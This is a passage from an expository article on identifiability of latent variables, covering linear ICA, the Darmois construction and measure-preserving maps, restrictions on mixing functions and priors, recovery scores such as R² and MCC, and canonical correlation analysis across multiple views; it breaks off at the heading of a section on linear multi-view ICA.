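# Identifying latent variables from multiple views or auxiliary variables

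## Latent variables and what it means to identify them

A latent variable, or latent, is a quantity that is not observed directly but generates the observed data. For example, if several people talk at once and the only record comes from microphones in the room, each person's voice is a latent. Statisticians faced the problem of recovering latents decades ago in factor analysis, and it arises again in neural networks that learn features from unlabelled data. Identifiability theory is about whether any amount of observed data could determine the latents, whatever the recovery method, and what remains undetermined if the data determine them only in part.

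Suppose the temperature s₁ and salinity s₂ of a tank of salt water vary independently. One instrument measures the water's electrical conductivity and another measures the speed of sound in it, and each reading depends nonlinearly on both temperature and salinity. The analyst has no calibration data, only a long list of paired readings x = (x₁, x₂). These readings are x = f(s), where s = (s₁, s₂) are the latent variables and the mixing function f is unknown. Most of the theory assumes that f is smooth and invertible, so two different states of the water never give the same pair of readings. Each pair of readings is a view of the latents, and a second pair of instruments, or the same pair a minute later, would supply another view. If the temperature varies differently by day and by night, the hour is an auxiliary variable, which is an observed quantity on which the distribution of the latents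 depends. The analyst wants to use the data to learn an encoder h that turns readings into estimates of the latents, ŝ = h(x). Ideally, h would be the inverse of f.

### The definition

The usual definition, as Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) give it in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, starts from a family of probability distributions P_θ, one for each value of a parameter θ. The model is identifiable if no two values of θ produce the same distribution of observations:

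P_θ(x) = P_θ′(x) for all x ⟹ θ = θ′

Their example is a coin. If the coin lands heads with probability θ, the long-run frequency of heads is θ, and the model is identifiable. In a second version, a computer draws a hidden number from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and prints "heads" whenever the number is not negative. The chance of heads then depends only on μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives heads about 69 per cent of the time, and so does a mean of 10 with a standard deviation of 20, so we can't distinguish the two from any number of flips.

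For the tank, the parameter is a pair: the mixing function f and the density p of the latents. Strict equality is too much to ask here, since nothing in the readings fixes which latent should carry the number 1, or whether temperature comes in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, therefore replace equality with an equivalence relation, written ~. Let M be the set of models under consideration, and write f∗p for the distribution of f(s) when s has density p. The model is identifiable up to ~ if, for any two members of M,

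f∗p = f′∗p′ ⟹ (f, p) ~ (f′, p′)

Equal distributions of observations thus imply equal parameters up to a stated set of transformations. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same idea in terms of the encoder h, which identifies the latents up to a set G of maps if h(f(s)) = g(s) for some g in G. Such a result does not apply if the true pair lies outside M, and it may be true but useless if G is large. *ICE-BeeM* (Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues, 2020) therefore requires an equivalence class narrow enough to support meaningful conclusions.

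Identifiability is a property of the model, not of the method used to fit it. The definition assumes that the whole distribution of x is known, which in practice would require an infinite sample. How close one can get with a finite sample is a question of estimation. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) describes an extreme case in which the latents keep one value for the entire recording. All the conditions of its identifiability theorem can still hold at each instant, but a thousand readings carry no more information than one, and the likelihood has no maximum.

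Optimisation, the search for the best fit to the available data, can also fail by itself, even when the model is identifiable. Forré analyses a standard gradient algorithm for linear mixing that requires the user to guess the shape of the latents' distributions. If the guess is bad enough, the algorithm moves away from the correct solution even when it starts close to it.

Inferring one latent value from one observation is a further problem. Suppose x = As + n, where A is a matrix and n is noise. Even someone who knew A perfectly could not subtract the noise exactly from today's reading, so they could have only a probability distribution over s. Yet Forré proves that under Gaussian noise the distribution of the latents can be identifiable up to order, scale and shift, provided that A has full column rank and no latent contains an independent Gaussian part. An analyst could then know very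 well how the tank's temperature varies over a year, in some unknown unit, but only roughly what it was at noon.

### Linear mixing and the Gaussian exception

Suppose for the moment that both instruments respond linearly. Classical factor analysis assumes x = As + n with latents that are Gaussian, uncorrelated and of unit variance. A scatter plot of such latents is a round cloud, and a round cloud looks the same after any rotation. One can therefore rotate the latents, rotate A back to compensate, and leave the distribution of the readings exactly as it was. To see this without noise, let A be an orthogonal matrix U, that is, a rotation with or without a reflection. The density of n readings is

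p(x) = (2π)^(−n/2) exp(−½‖Uᵀx‖²) = (2π)^(−n/2) exp(−½‖x‖²)

and U has dropped out. Counting leads to the same conclusion. The covariances fix a zero-mean Gaussian distribution completely, and there are n(n+1)/2 of them, against n² entries in A. Two instruments supply three numbers for four unknowns, which leaves one angle free. Ten instruments supply 55 for 100.

A common first step is whitening, a linear transformation that makes the readings uncorrelated with unit variance. This reduces the unknown A to an orthogonal matrix. Gresele and colleagues explain that whitening cannot determine which orthogonal matrix, because any rotation of white data is also white. Independence is a stronger condition than zero correlation, and that additional requirement could determine the rotation.

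Independent component analysis (ICA) keeps the linear mixing and assumes independent latents, but drops the Gaussian assumption. The theorem behind it goes back to Darmois and Skitovich in the 1950s and to Comon in 1994. In Forré's version, As + μ and A′s′ + μ′ are two descriptions of the same readings, where A and A′ are square and invertible, the latents within each description are independent, and no latent is constant. If at most one component of s is Gaussian, then A′ = APΛ, where P is a permutation matrix and Λ is an invertible diagonal matrix. The latents in the two descriptions therefore agree up to order, sign, scale and a constant shift. Fixing their means at zero and their variances at one leaves only order and sign undetermined.

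For two latents the proof takes a few lines. It is a special case of the one that Hyvärinen and colleagues give, and it assumes smooth log densities, which Forré's version does not need. After whitening, any candidate latents y are a rotation of the true ones through some angle θ (a reflection would only change a sign), so that

s₁ = y₁ cos θ + y₂ sin θ and s₂ = −y₁ sin θ + y₂ cos θ

Write L₁ and L₂ for the log densities of s₁ and s₂. The log density of y is then L₁(s₁) + L₂(s₂). If y₁ and y₂ are independent, it is also a function of y₁ plus a function of y₂, so its mixed second derivative must vanish everywhere:

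sin θ cos θ [L₁″(s₁) − L₂″(s₂)] = 0

This holds if sin θ cos θ = 0. Then θ is a multiple of 90 degrees, and the rotation only swaps the latents or flips their signs. Otherwise the bracket must be zero for every s₁ and s₂. Since s₁ and s₂ vary freely, both second derivatives must equal the same constant. A log density with a constant second derivative is Gaussian, so any other angle is possible only if both latents are Gaussian.

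If temperature and salinity are both uniform over some range, the possible states fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees turns it into a diamond, where the coordinates are dependent because when one is at its extreme, the other must be zero. Algorithms can detect the difference through excess kurtosis, a measure based on fourth moments that is zero for a Gaussian. It is −1.2 for a uniform latent and −0.6 for an equal mixture of two. Forré shows that no unit-variance mixture of independent latents has a larger absolute kurtosis than the most extreme latent in it, so one can look for latents by looking for extremes of kurtosis. The theorem itself does not require nonzero excess kurtosis. It also covers a latent that takes the values −a, 0 and a with probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6, which has zero excess kurtosis but is not Gaussian.

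If a larger set of latents includes two Gaussians, the free rotation returns, but only among the Gaussians. A more general theorem in Forré's notes shows that the column of A for a non-Gaussian latent is still fixed up to scale. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) includes the result that, when the data follow the ICA model, it is enough to test the estimated latents for independence in pairs rather than jointly.

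All of this requires f to be linear. A 1952 construction by Darmois shows that when f is nonlinear and unknown, independence is not enough to identify the latents, whatever their distributions.

### Grades of recovery

Guarantees that hold "up to a stated set of transformations" differ greatly in usefulness, depending on the set. The table lists the sets that recur in the literature and what each would mean for the tank. The latents are assumed to be centred and, in the row on rotation, scaled to unit variance.

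| What remains unknown | Estimate in terms of the true latents | What the analyst can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Any invertible map | ŝ = g(s) | Whether the water was in the same state at two moments |
| Affine map | ŝ = Bs + b, with B invertible | Also whether one state lay halfway between two others |
| Rotation | ŝ = Us, with U orthogonal | Also how far apart two states were, in standardised units |
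| Component-wise ambiguity | ŝ₁ = g₁(s₁) and ŝ₂ = g₂(s₂), or swapped | Whether one quantity changed while the other stood still |
| Order, sign and scale | ŝ₁ = a₁s₁ and ŝ₂ = a₂s₂, or swapped | Also how many times larger one change in temperature was than another |

Recovering the latent variables up to any invertible map is trivial. The raw readings are already an invertible function of temperature and salinity, so an encoder that copies its input achieves it.

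An affine ambiguity is much better than that. Three states with known temperature and salinity, not all on one line, are enough to solve for the six numbers in B and b, and every noiseless reading can then be converted into both quantities. Without those labelled states, no output of the encoder can be read as the temperature, because each may be a blend, say two parts temperature to one part salinity. The same is true when only a rotation remains unknown, although the analyst then has to find only a single angle and perhaps a reflection.

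With a component-wise ambiguity, one output responds only to temperature and the other only to salinity. A single intervention, such as heating the tank, shows which is which. Because a continuous invertible function of one variable either always increases or always decreases, the analyst can also rank the days by temperature, though the order may be reversed. She cannot compare the sizes of two changes, because the unknown function may stretch one part of the range and compress another. For that she needs recovery up to order, sign and scale, which linear ICA provides.

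The rows of the table can't all be ranked by strength, because neither the set of affine maps nor the set of component-wise maps contains the other. An affine map keeps straight lines straight but can mix the latents, while a component-wise map keeps the latents separate but can bend the lines. The better choice depends on the use. A predictor trained on labelled data can easily undo a linear mixture, but someone who wants to interpret each output needs the latents to be separate.

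Many theorems also fall between the rows. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, recover certain functions of the single latents, T₁(s₁), T₂(s₂) and so on, up to an unknown invertible matrix. That matrix reduces to a permutation if, roughly, no latent has a distribution that changes only in its mean. Even then, the functions need not be invertible. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that in the simplest models of this type, one recovers only the squares of the latents, so the analyst would know how far the temperature was from its average but not whether it was above or below. Lachapelle, Rodriguez and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization*, call a learned model "disentangled" when it matches the true one up to a permutation of this kind, whereas Hyvärinen and colleagues find the word vague and poorly defined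 in general use.

### Scoring recovery in experiments

To check a theorem in practice, researchers simulate data from known latents, train an encoder and compare its outputs with the truth. Two scores dominate. The coefficient of determination, R², comes from a linear regression of the true latents on the encoder's outputs:

R² = 1 − Σ‖s − Bŝ − b‖² / Σ‖s − s̄‖²

Here B and b are the fitted coefficients, s̄ is the mean of the true latents, and the sums run over samples, preferably ones not used to fit the regression. An encoder that recovers the latents up to an affine map has an R² of 1.

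The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is for one-to-one recovery. Let r(i, j) be the absolute correlation between true latent i and output j, and let π assign a different output to each of the d latents. Then, in the form that *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* (2026) uses,

MCC = max over π of (1/d) Σᵢ r(i, π(i))

Among 62 papers on nonlinear ICA and causal representation learning from 2020 to 2025, Joshi and colleagues counted 25 that relied on MCC and nine that relied on R². Some studies use both. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026), for instance, uses MCC for single latents and R² for groups of latents that can be recovered only jointly under its theory.

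R² and MCC can differ widely for the same encoder. Suppose temperature (s₁) and salinity (s₂) are independent with unit variance, and the encoder outputs (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2. A linear regression on these outputs recovers both latents without error, so R² is 1. Every absolute correlation between a latent and an output is 1/√2, so MCC is 0.71. This is the lowest MCC that any rotation of two uncorrelated latents can give, so here 0.71 means the latents are as mixed as possible. With 16 latents in equal mixtures, and signs chosen to keep the outputs uncorrelated, R² is still 1 but MCC falls to 0.25.

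In the opposite case, an encoder separates the latents perfectly but returns their cubes. For standard Gaussian latents, R² is then 0.60 and MCC is 0.77. Replacing Pearson correlation with Spearman's rank correlation raises MCC to 1, because cubing preserves the ranking. MCC should therefore use rank correlation when a nonlinear model's guarantee is component-wise.

Dependence between the latents is a more serious problem, because many theorems allow it. Suppose an encoder outputs 3s₁ + 2s₂ and 2s₁ + 3s₂, and the latents have equal variance. MCC is 0.83 if the latents are uncorrelated and 0.98 if their correlation is 0.9. Joshi and colleagues derive the general result that MCC for mixed outputs approaches 1 as the latents become more strongly correlated, and they recommend R² for such data. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025) object in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* that R² measures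 how well one can predict the latents, not whether the encoder has identified them. They add that when one latent causes another, both MCC and R² may be high for a representation that does not meet the theory's guarantee.

Small samples inflate MCC too, since the matching picks out the largest chance correlations. In the simulations of Joshi and colleagues, outputs of pure noise had an MCC of 0.83 when there were only twice as many samples as outputs, while R² stayed near zero. They advise authors to report a random encoder's score next to the trained encoder's, which would take almost no extra work.

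The true latents are unknown in real recordings, so neither score can be computed directly. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) describes one substitute: train the encoder twice from different random starting points and compute MCC between the two sets of outputs. A low value is evidence against recovery up to order and scale, but a high value is harder to interpret, because a training procedure that favors one particular rotation would return it both times even if it were wrong.

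## Why independent samples of one view do not determine the latents

Independence is enough to identify the latents of a linear model if at most one of them is Gaussian. If f can be nonlinear, an encoder can reproduce the distribution of the readings exactly, return independent outputs with the right densities, and still have an MCC of 0.16, as an example below shows.

The impossibility result assumes that the samples are independent draws from one distribution, that the latents are independent of one another, and that the mixing function can be any smooth invertible function. Under the first assumption, the order of the samples carries no information, so even from endless readings of the tank, the analyst could learn only the joint density p(x₁, x₂). Many combinations of a mixing function and independent latents produce that same density, and they do not agree even up to a component-wise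 ambiguity.

### The Darmois construction

Darmois's recipe turns any two continuous variables into two independent ones. Let F(x₁) be the probability that a conductivity reading is at most x₁. Let F(x₂ | x₁) be the probability that the speed of sound is at most x₂ at moments when the conductivity equals x₁. The new variables are

y₁ = F(x₁) and y₂ = F(x₂ | x₁)

So y₁ is the percentile of the current conductivity among all readings, and y₂ is the percentile of the current speed of sound among readings with the same conductivity. Any continuous variable becomes uniform between 0 and 1 when one replaces it with its percentile. At a fixed value of x₁, y₂ is therefore uniform, and it is uniform at every other value of x₁ too. Its distribution does not depend on x₁, which means that y₂ and y₁ are independent. The change-of-variables formula gives the same answer. Since y₁ does not depend on x₂,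 the Jacobian determinant is just ∂y₁/∂x₁ times ∂y₂/∂x₂, and

p(y₁, y₂) = p(x₁) p(x₂ | x₁) / [p(x₁) p(x₂ | x₁)] = 1

everywhere on the unit square.

The inverse of the recipe is a mixing function that produces the readings from two independent uniform latents, and no amount of data can rule it out. But y₁ is just conductivity on a different scale, which depends on both temperature and salinity. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls this case absurd, because any observed variable could be taken as a latent. Starting with the speed of sound would give a different solution, and Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that so would starting with any smooth combination h(x₁, x₂) of the two readings.

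Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that the problem always has infinitely many solutions if the mixing functions are unrestricted. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) restates the main theorem of the journal article that followed in 1999. The theorem generalises Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation, which takes vectors one at a time and subtracts from each whatever it shares with the earlier ones. Here, each reading is instead replaced by yᵢ = F(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), which removes all dependence on the earlier readings, not only correlation. This turns any n readings with a joint density into n independent uniform variables.

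A problem that linear ICA can solve shows how much the extra freedom matters. Let temperature and salinity, suitably rescaled, be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and let the readings be x₁ = s₁ + s₂ and x₂ = s₂. Linear ICA recovers both latents. Darmois's recipe gives

y₁ = (s₁ + s₂)²/2 and y₂ = s₂/(s₁ + s₂)

when s₁ + s₂ is at most 1, and the mirror image of these formulas when it is larger. These outputs are independent and uniform, exactly like the true latents. But the states (0.2, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.2) differ in both temperature and salinity, and y₁ is 0.32 in each. MCC works out at 0.68, slightly below the 0.71 of an equal linear mixture. Rank correlation would not raise it, because the latents and the outputs are all uniform already. (The recipe has a crease along the line s₁ + s₂ = 1, where the two formulas meet. With smooth, positive densities there would be no crease.)

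The non-Gaussianity of the latents in this example no longer helps identify them, because a nonlinear encoder can give each output any distribution while keeping the outputs independent. If Q is the inverse of the temperature's cumulative distribution function, then Q(y₁) has the same distribution as the temperature. An analyst who knew the distributions of temperature and salinity in advance could match both and still have the wrong latents.

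Independent outputs are not evidence that the latents are independent. Gresele and colleagues note that the recipe works just as well when the true latents are dependent. They conclude that if the samples are independent and the model uses the same prior (the density it assumes for the latents) for every sample, no prior is sufficient for identifiability, whether or not it treats the latents as independent.

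### Maps that leave the distribution of the latents unchanged

We can also construct wrong solutions from the correct mixing function f. A map m is measure-preserving if m(s) has the same distribution as the latents s. Then f(m(s)) has the same distribution as f(s), so the composite of f and m is another mixing function that fits the observations equally well under the same prior.

Take two independent standard Gaussian latents and rotate each point (s₁, s₂) about the origin by an angle of r² radians, where r² = s₁² + s₂²:

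m₁ = s₁ cos r² − s₂ sin r² and m₂ = s₁ sin r² + s₂ cos r²

One can think of the Gaussian distribution as rings around the origin, with all directions equally likely on each ring. The map rotates each ring by its own angle. This leaves the distribution unchanged, because every point stays at the same distance from the origin and each ring is still uniform after the rotation.

The individual points do move. The point (1, 0), with r² = 1, goes to about (0.54, 0.84), and (2, 0), with r² = 4, goes to about (−1.31, −1.51). A linear map would send (2, 0) to twice the image of (1, 0), which is (1.08, 1.68). This map is therefore not linear, and the ambiguity is much worse than the rotation in Gaussian factor analysis. R² is 0.04 here, whereas an ordinary rotation would leave it at 1, and MCC is 0.16. Any smooth function of r² would also work as the angle, so a whole function is left undetermined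 rather than a single number.

Gresele and colleagues describe a version of the same trick for any independent latents with smooth densities. It converts each latent to its percentile and each percentile to the corresponding value of a standard Gaussian, applies a rotation, and then reverses the two conversions. With uniform latents and a rotation of 45 degrees, the state (0.5, 0.5) is unchanged, while (0.9, 0.5) becomes (1.28, 0) on the Gaussian scale, then (0.91, 0.91) after the rotation, and finally about (0.82, 0.82). The two states differ only in temperature, yet both outputs rise by the same amount.

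A wrong solution can also differ from the true one in only one region. In *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022) start with latents that are uniform on a cube. They pick a ball inside the cube and rotate each point in it around the ball's centre by an angle that shrinks to zero at the surface. The resulting mixing function agrees with the true one everywhere outside the ball, so even careful calibration of the instruments there would not reveal the difference. There are uncountably many such deformations.

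### What this meant for unsupervised disentanglement

In the late 2010s, many researchers tried to learn "disentangled" features from unlabelled images with variational autoencoders (VAEs). A VAE has an encoder network, a decoder network that turns latents back into observations, and a prior on the latents. Researchers usually added a penalty that pushed the encoder's outputs towards independence.

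*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello et al., 2019) proves that independent samples of one view cannot determine the latents without further assumptions. For two or more independent latents, infinitely many maps preserve their joint distribution while making every output depend on every latent almost everywhere. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe the argument as a slight variation on Darmois's. They add that the problem is worse for standard VAEs, because rotating the latents also leaves their Gaussian prior unchanged.

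Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven data sets. They found that the random seed and each method's settings affected the scores more than the choice of method did, and they found no reliable way to pick out the well-disentangled models without labels.

The theorem shows that bad solutions exist and fit as well as good ones, but not that training will find them, so it does not fully explain the experiment. Buchholz and colleagues observe that VAEs often do recover meaningful features, and they cite work which found that VAE training favours decoders in which different latents move the output in perpendicular directions. If this is why some of the models succeeded, their success depended on an unstated restriction on f that may not hold on other data.

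The theory for the general problem has not changed since. *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (2025) still cites Darmois's construction and measure-preserving maps as the reasons ICA is not identifiable when the mixing functions and distributions are arbitrary. One way around them is to use samples that are not all drawn independently from one distribution, such as a time series or data with an auxiliary variable. Otherwise, one must assume more about f or the prior.

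### Restricting the mixing function

An early compromise, post-nonlinear mixing, assumes linear mixing followed by a separate distortion in each instrument, so that xᵢ = gᵢ(aᵢ₁s₁ + aᵢ₂s₂). This model is identifiable. Other proposals limit how many observed variables each latent can affect. Most of the results below instead restrict the Jacobian matrix J of f, whose column j contains the rates at which the readings change with latent j.

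Too strong a constraint on J reduces the problem to linear ICA. If J is orthogonal at every point, f locally preserves distances and angles. Hyvärinen and colleagues show that any such function between spaces of equal dimension is affine, so the condition excludes every nonlinear f.

Conformal maps are slightly more flexible. They preserve angles but can stretch space by a different factor at each point:

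J(s) = λ(s)O(s), with λ(s) a nonzero number and O(s) an orthogonal matrix

Buchholz and colleagues prove that ICA with conformal mixing of three or more latents is identifiable up to order, sign, a shift and one shared scale factor, which is a stronger guarantee than component-wise identifiability. At most one latent may be Gaussian, and each must have a reasonably smooth density on some interval. If each latent may also pass through its own unknown monotonic function before the conformal map, recovery is component-wise, as long as the same data could not have come from a conformal mixture with two or more Gaussian latents.

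The conformal result is less general than it sounds. By a theorem of Liouville, every conformal map from a region of n-dimensional space into the same space, with n at least 3, has the form

f(s) = b + αA(s − a)/|s − a|^ε, with A orthogonal and ε equal to 0 or 2

When ε = 0, the map is a rotation or reflection with a change of scale and a shift, which linear ICA already covers. When ε = 2, the map also inverts space around the point a. With three latents and three instruments, no other nonlinearity is possible. Many more conformal maps exist when the observations have more dimensions than the latents, such as when a few latents generate an image of thousands of pixels. The theorem applies to that case too.

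Two latents are a special case because the plane has a very large family of conformal maps. The 1999 article already showed that two latents can be recovered up to a rotation if the analyst knows where f sends one point. In *Publications*, an annotated list of his papers, Hyvärinen describes this part of the article as an identifiable model with a strong restriction on the nonlinearity. Buchholz and colleagues remove both the need for a known point and the rotation ambiguity, provided that each latent varies over a bounded interval on which its density is bounded above and away from zero.

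Orthogonal coordinate transformations are a much larger class. The columns of J must be perpendicular, which makes JᵀJ diagonal, but they can have any lengths. Polar coordinates are an example. In the tank, small changes in temperature and salinity would move the pair of readings in perpendicular directions. Gresele and colleagues proposed this condition in 2021 and called it independent mechanism analysis. They reason that the latents should influence the observations in ways that are not tuned to one another. In a room with several microphones, for example, one speaker's position would not depend on where the others stand.

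The condition excludes Darmois's solution except in a trivial case. In the rival mixing function, x₁ depends only on y₁, so the second column of J is (0, b) with b ≠ 0. If the first column is (a, c), the two are perpendicular only if bc = 0, which requires c = 0. Then x₂ depends only on y₂, so the readings were already independent.

To use the condition in training, one can add a penalty to the likelihood:

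Σⱼ log ‖column j of J‖ − log |det J|

The penalty is zero when the columns are perpendicular and positive otherwise. In 2021 experiments by Gresele and colleagues, maximum likelihood performed better with this penalty than without it.

Neither paper proves full identifiability for this class, but Buchholz and colleagues prove a local version. Suppose we gradually deform an orthogonal coordinate transformation f, keeping it fixed near the edge of the latents' range. If every intermediate function is also an orthogonal coordinate transformation and the distribution of the readings never changes, then f has not changed at all. This rules out the rotating balls described above, but not a different solution that no gradual deformation can reach. For linear functions that stretch each latent by a random factor and then rotate the result, the condition at the edge is unnecessary for almost every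 choice of factors. Buchholz and colleagues conjecture that typical cases are globally identifiable, but leave both a precise statement and a proof to future work.

One exception is readings that form a standard Gaussian cloud. Their two coordinates x₁ and x₂ are independent, but so are their polar coordinates, the distance from the origin and the direction. Both pairs are orthogonal coordinates, so an analyst who assumed only independent latents and orthogonal coordinates could not tell which pair generated the readings. Buchholz and colleagues extend this to every smooth distribution that looks the same in all directions. They do not regard it as a serious obstacle, because such distributions are rare and the polar solution stops being invertible at the edge of the latents' range. A full theorem would still have to exclude these cases explicitly, much as linear ICA excludes Gaussians.

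Volume-preserving maps, for which det J = 1, are too flexible to determine the latents. The rotation by r² preserves volume, so combining it with any volume-preserving f gives another volume-preserving function. Buchholz and colleagues prove that a continuous family of rival solutions exists for every twice differentiable density with bounded gradient, even when the analyst knows that density exactly. Calibrating f with labelled states does not help much either. In three or more dimensions, a volume-preserving map can send any finite set of distinct points to any other set of the same size, so even a thousand labelled states would leave f undetermined between them.

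Conformal maps have been compared to moving a solid, and volume-preserving maps to stirring a liquid. Conformality is also the more restrictive condition on the Jacobian J. For ten latents, it imposes 54 equations on J at each point, while volume preservation imposes one.

### Restricting the prior

Researchers have considered mixture priors as a way to avoid restricting f so severely. A Gaussian mixture is a weighted sum of Gaussian densities, and its clusters might replace the labels an auxiliary variable would provide.

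A mixture prior alone is not enough to identify the latents. Let g be Darmois's construction applied to the latents, with the percentiles converted to Gaussian values. It turns latents with any smooth, positive joint density into independent standard Gaussians. Consider the map that applies g, rotates each point by an angle r², where r is its distance from the origin, and then applies the inverse of g. This map preserves the original density, however many Gaussians the mixture has. A mixture prior can therefore give identifiability only when combined with some restriction on f.

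Kivva and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability of Deep Generative Models Without Auxiliary Information*, prove that the latents are identifiable up to an affine map if their prior is a Gaussian mixture and f is injective and piecewise affine, as many neural networks are. A piecewise affine f divides the latent space into regions and is affine in each one, so within a small region the density of the observations matches that of a Gaussian mixture. Gaussian mixture densities are analytic, so their values in a small region determine them everywhere. If two models give the same distribution of observations, their priors must therefore agree up to an affine map, and a further argument extends this to f. Separating the individual latents requires more assumptions about the mixture components.

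This theorem requires neither a second view nor a label, but in practice it does little to rule out wrong latents. With enough pieces, piecewise affine functions can approximate the problematic measure-preserving maps arbitrarily closely. A model that uses such an approximation would have badly wrong latents but almost the right distribution of observations. The theorem guarantees that the two distributions differ, but the difference can be too small to detect in any realistic sample. A useful guarantee would need some limit on the number of pieces or the complexity of f.

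Willetts and Paige (2021), in *I Don't Need u*, offer empirical evidence instead. Their models learn clusters from the observations and use them in place of an observed auxiliary variable. The latents agreed across training runs as well as those of models that had the real labels. This suggests that training reaches similar solutions each time, but it does not prove that no others exist or that the ones it finds are right.

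Wei and Sun (2026), in *PDGMM-VAE*, give every latent its own Gaussian mixture prior and learn the mixtures along with the encoder and decoder. Their main symmetry theorem shows that swapping two latents leaves the VAE's training objective unchanged if all latents share one prior, but always changes it if all the priors differ. Distinct priors therefore remove the ambiguity in the order of the latents, which was the least harmful one. They do not exclude the percentile-and-rotation maps of Gresele and colleagues, which preserve any set of independent priors with smooth densities, even if each latent has a different prior.

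Wei and Sun also analyse training. Let m be the encoder's mean estimate of a latent, and suppose that one cluster with centre μ and variance v dominates near m. The part of the objective that compares the estimate with the prior then has a gradient of about (m − μ)/v, so each training step pulls the estimate towards the cluster's centre. Wei and Sun use this to explain why different outputs specialise in different latents. They state that this explanation is not an identifiability theorem for nonlinear mixing, and their recovery result covers only linear mixing with little noise. However, they report successful recovery in simulations with independent samples, under both linear and nonlinear mixing.

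Those simulations are evidence about the mixing functions they used. They cannot show that the prior was responsible, since a network may also favour simple decoders. Wei and Sun point out that Gaussian mixtures can approximate any continuous density on the line that vanishes at infinity. This helps in fitting the data, but it also means that a mixture prior with enough components rules out almost none of these densities.

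### Whether the restrictions can be checked

Data from a single view can sometimes refute a restriction on f, but cannot confirm one. In the earlier example, the latents s₁ and s₂ were uniform, with x₁ = s₁ + s₂ and x₂ = s₂. If the true latents were instead Darmois's y₁ and y₂, and the inverse of his construction produced the readings, the readings would have exactly the same distribution. Linear ICA would still fit them perfectly and return s₁ and s₂, which would be the wrong latents.

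A bad fit is more informative than a good one because it can show that an assumption is false. Most distributions of three readings could not have come from three independent latents through a conformal map, so an analyst who wrongly assumed such a map would often find out. An analyst cannot test mixture priors with piecewise affine functions this way, because these models can approximate any distribution of readings as closely as one likes.

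Evidence for a restriction on f must therefore come from outside the data, such as from the physics of the instruments. Even then, f is more likely to be close to the restricted class of functions than exactly in it. Buchholz and colleagues point out that a function whose Jacobian is everywhere close to a rotation must itself be close to a single rotation. They suggest that similar results could show how much a small violation matters in ICA, but do not derive them.

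Latents can sometimes be identified without a second view or an auxiliary variable, as in linear ICA, conformal mixing and the theorem of Kivva and colleagues. The impossibility result shows only that, when the samples are independent and f is arbitrary, no assumption about the distribution of the latents is enough to identify them. Someone with only one view therefore has to know something about f. Adding a sensor or changing the conditions may make it possible to leave f unrestricted, but this depends on what the new data contribute. As *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* points out, a second view that is identical to the first adds nothing.

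## How many views are needed for linear factors and hidden classes

A second view with errors of its own can add information that an exact copy cannot. We can count how much each extra view contributes in two older kinds of model. In one, every view is a linear function of the latents plus noise. In the other, the latent is a class, such as whether a water sample is contaminated. In both, two views leave some parameters undetermined that a third view can determine.

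### Canonical correlation analysis

Suppose two probes at opposite ends of the tank each take ten readings. The readings all depend linearly on the tank's temperature and salinity, and also on local currents and electronic noise that affect only one probe. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which Hotelling (1936) introduced in *Relations Between Two Sets of Variates*, can be used to find what the probes share. It finds a weighted sum of each probe's readings so that the two sums are as correlated as possible, then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. This can be done by whitening each view and taking the singular value decomposition of the covariance matrix between the whitened views. The singular values are the canonical correlations, and only two of them are nonzero in this example. Karakasis and Saad (2026) point out in *From Common Information to Canonical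 Correlation Analysis and Beyond* that the shared part of the readings may be much weaker than the rest, so a method that ranks signals by energy, rather than by correlation as CCA does, could discard it.

Bach and Jordan (2005), in *A Probabilistic Interpretation of Canonical Correlation Analysis*, connected this procedure to a latent variable model:

x₁ = W₁s + n₁ and x₂ = W₂s + n₂

The latents s are independent standard Gaussians. The noise in each view is Gaussian, can have any covariance matrix, and is independent of the latents and of the noise in the other view. The canonical directions then give the maximum-likelihood estimates of W₁ and W₂.

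These estimates are not unique. The views are connected only through their cross-covariance matrix W₁W₂ᵀ, which stays the same if we replace W₁ with W₁M and W₂ with W₂M⁻ᵀ, for any invertible M. Each view's own covariance must also stay the same, but the unknown noise covariance can change to compensate, as long as it remains a valid covariance matrix. Every rotation M meets this condition, and so do many other matrices. For example, with one latent and one unit-variance reading per view, a correlation of 0.48 is consistent with weights of 0.8 and 0.6, or 0.6 and 0.8, so the analyst cannot tell which probe is noisier. Two views do determine the shared subspace, which is the space spanned by the columns of each W. The analyst can therefore reduce a probe's ten readings to two numbers that carry all its information about temperature and salinity, but each number may mix temperature with salinity.

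With a third view, the example with one latent has a unique solution up to sign, because the three correlations give w₁² = r₁₂r₁₃/r₂₃. For several latents, let Mᵢ be the matrix that transforms Wᵢ. Now MᵢMⱼᵀ = I must hold for every pair of views. M₁ and M₂ therefore both equal the inverse transpose of M₃, so they are the same matrix, and M₁M₂ᵀ = I makes it orthogonal. The remaining ambiguity is a rotation or reflection, and more views of this kind would not remove it, because it is the same ambiguity as in Gaussian factor analysis.

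In small samples, a high canonical correlation is also weak evidence of a shared latent. With 30 readings per probe and 50 samples, at least 11 canonical correlations equal exactly 1 even if the probes are in different tanks. This happens because the samples span at most 49 dimensions after centring, and two 30-dimensional subspaces of that space must overlap in at least 11. Karakasis and Saad warn that the transformations themselves can create agreement, especially when they come from a rich class, as in nonlinear versions of CCA.

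### Linear multi-view ICA

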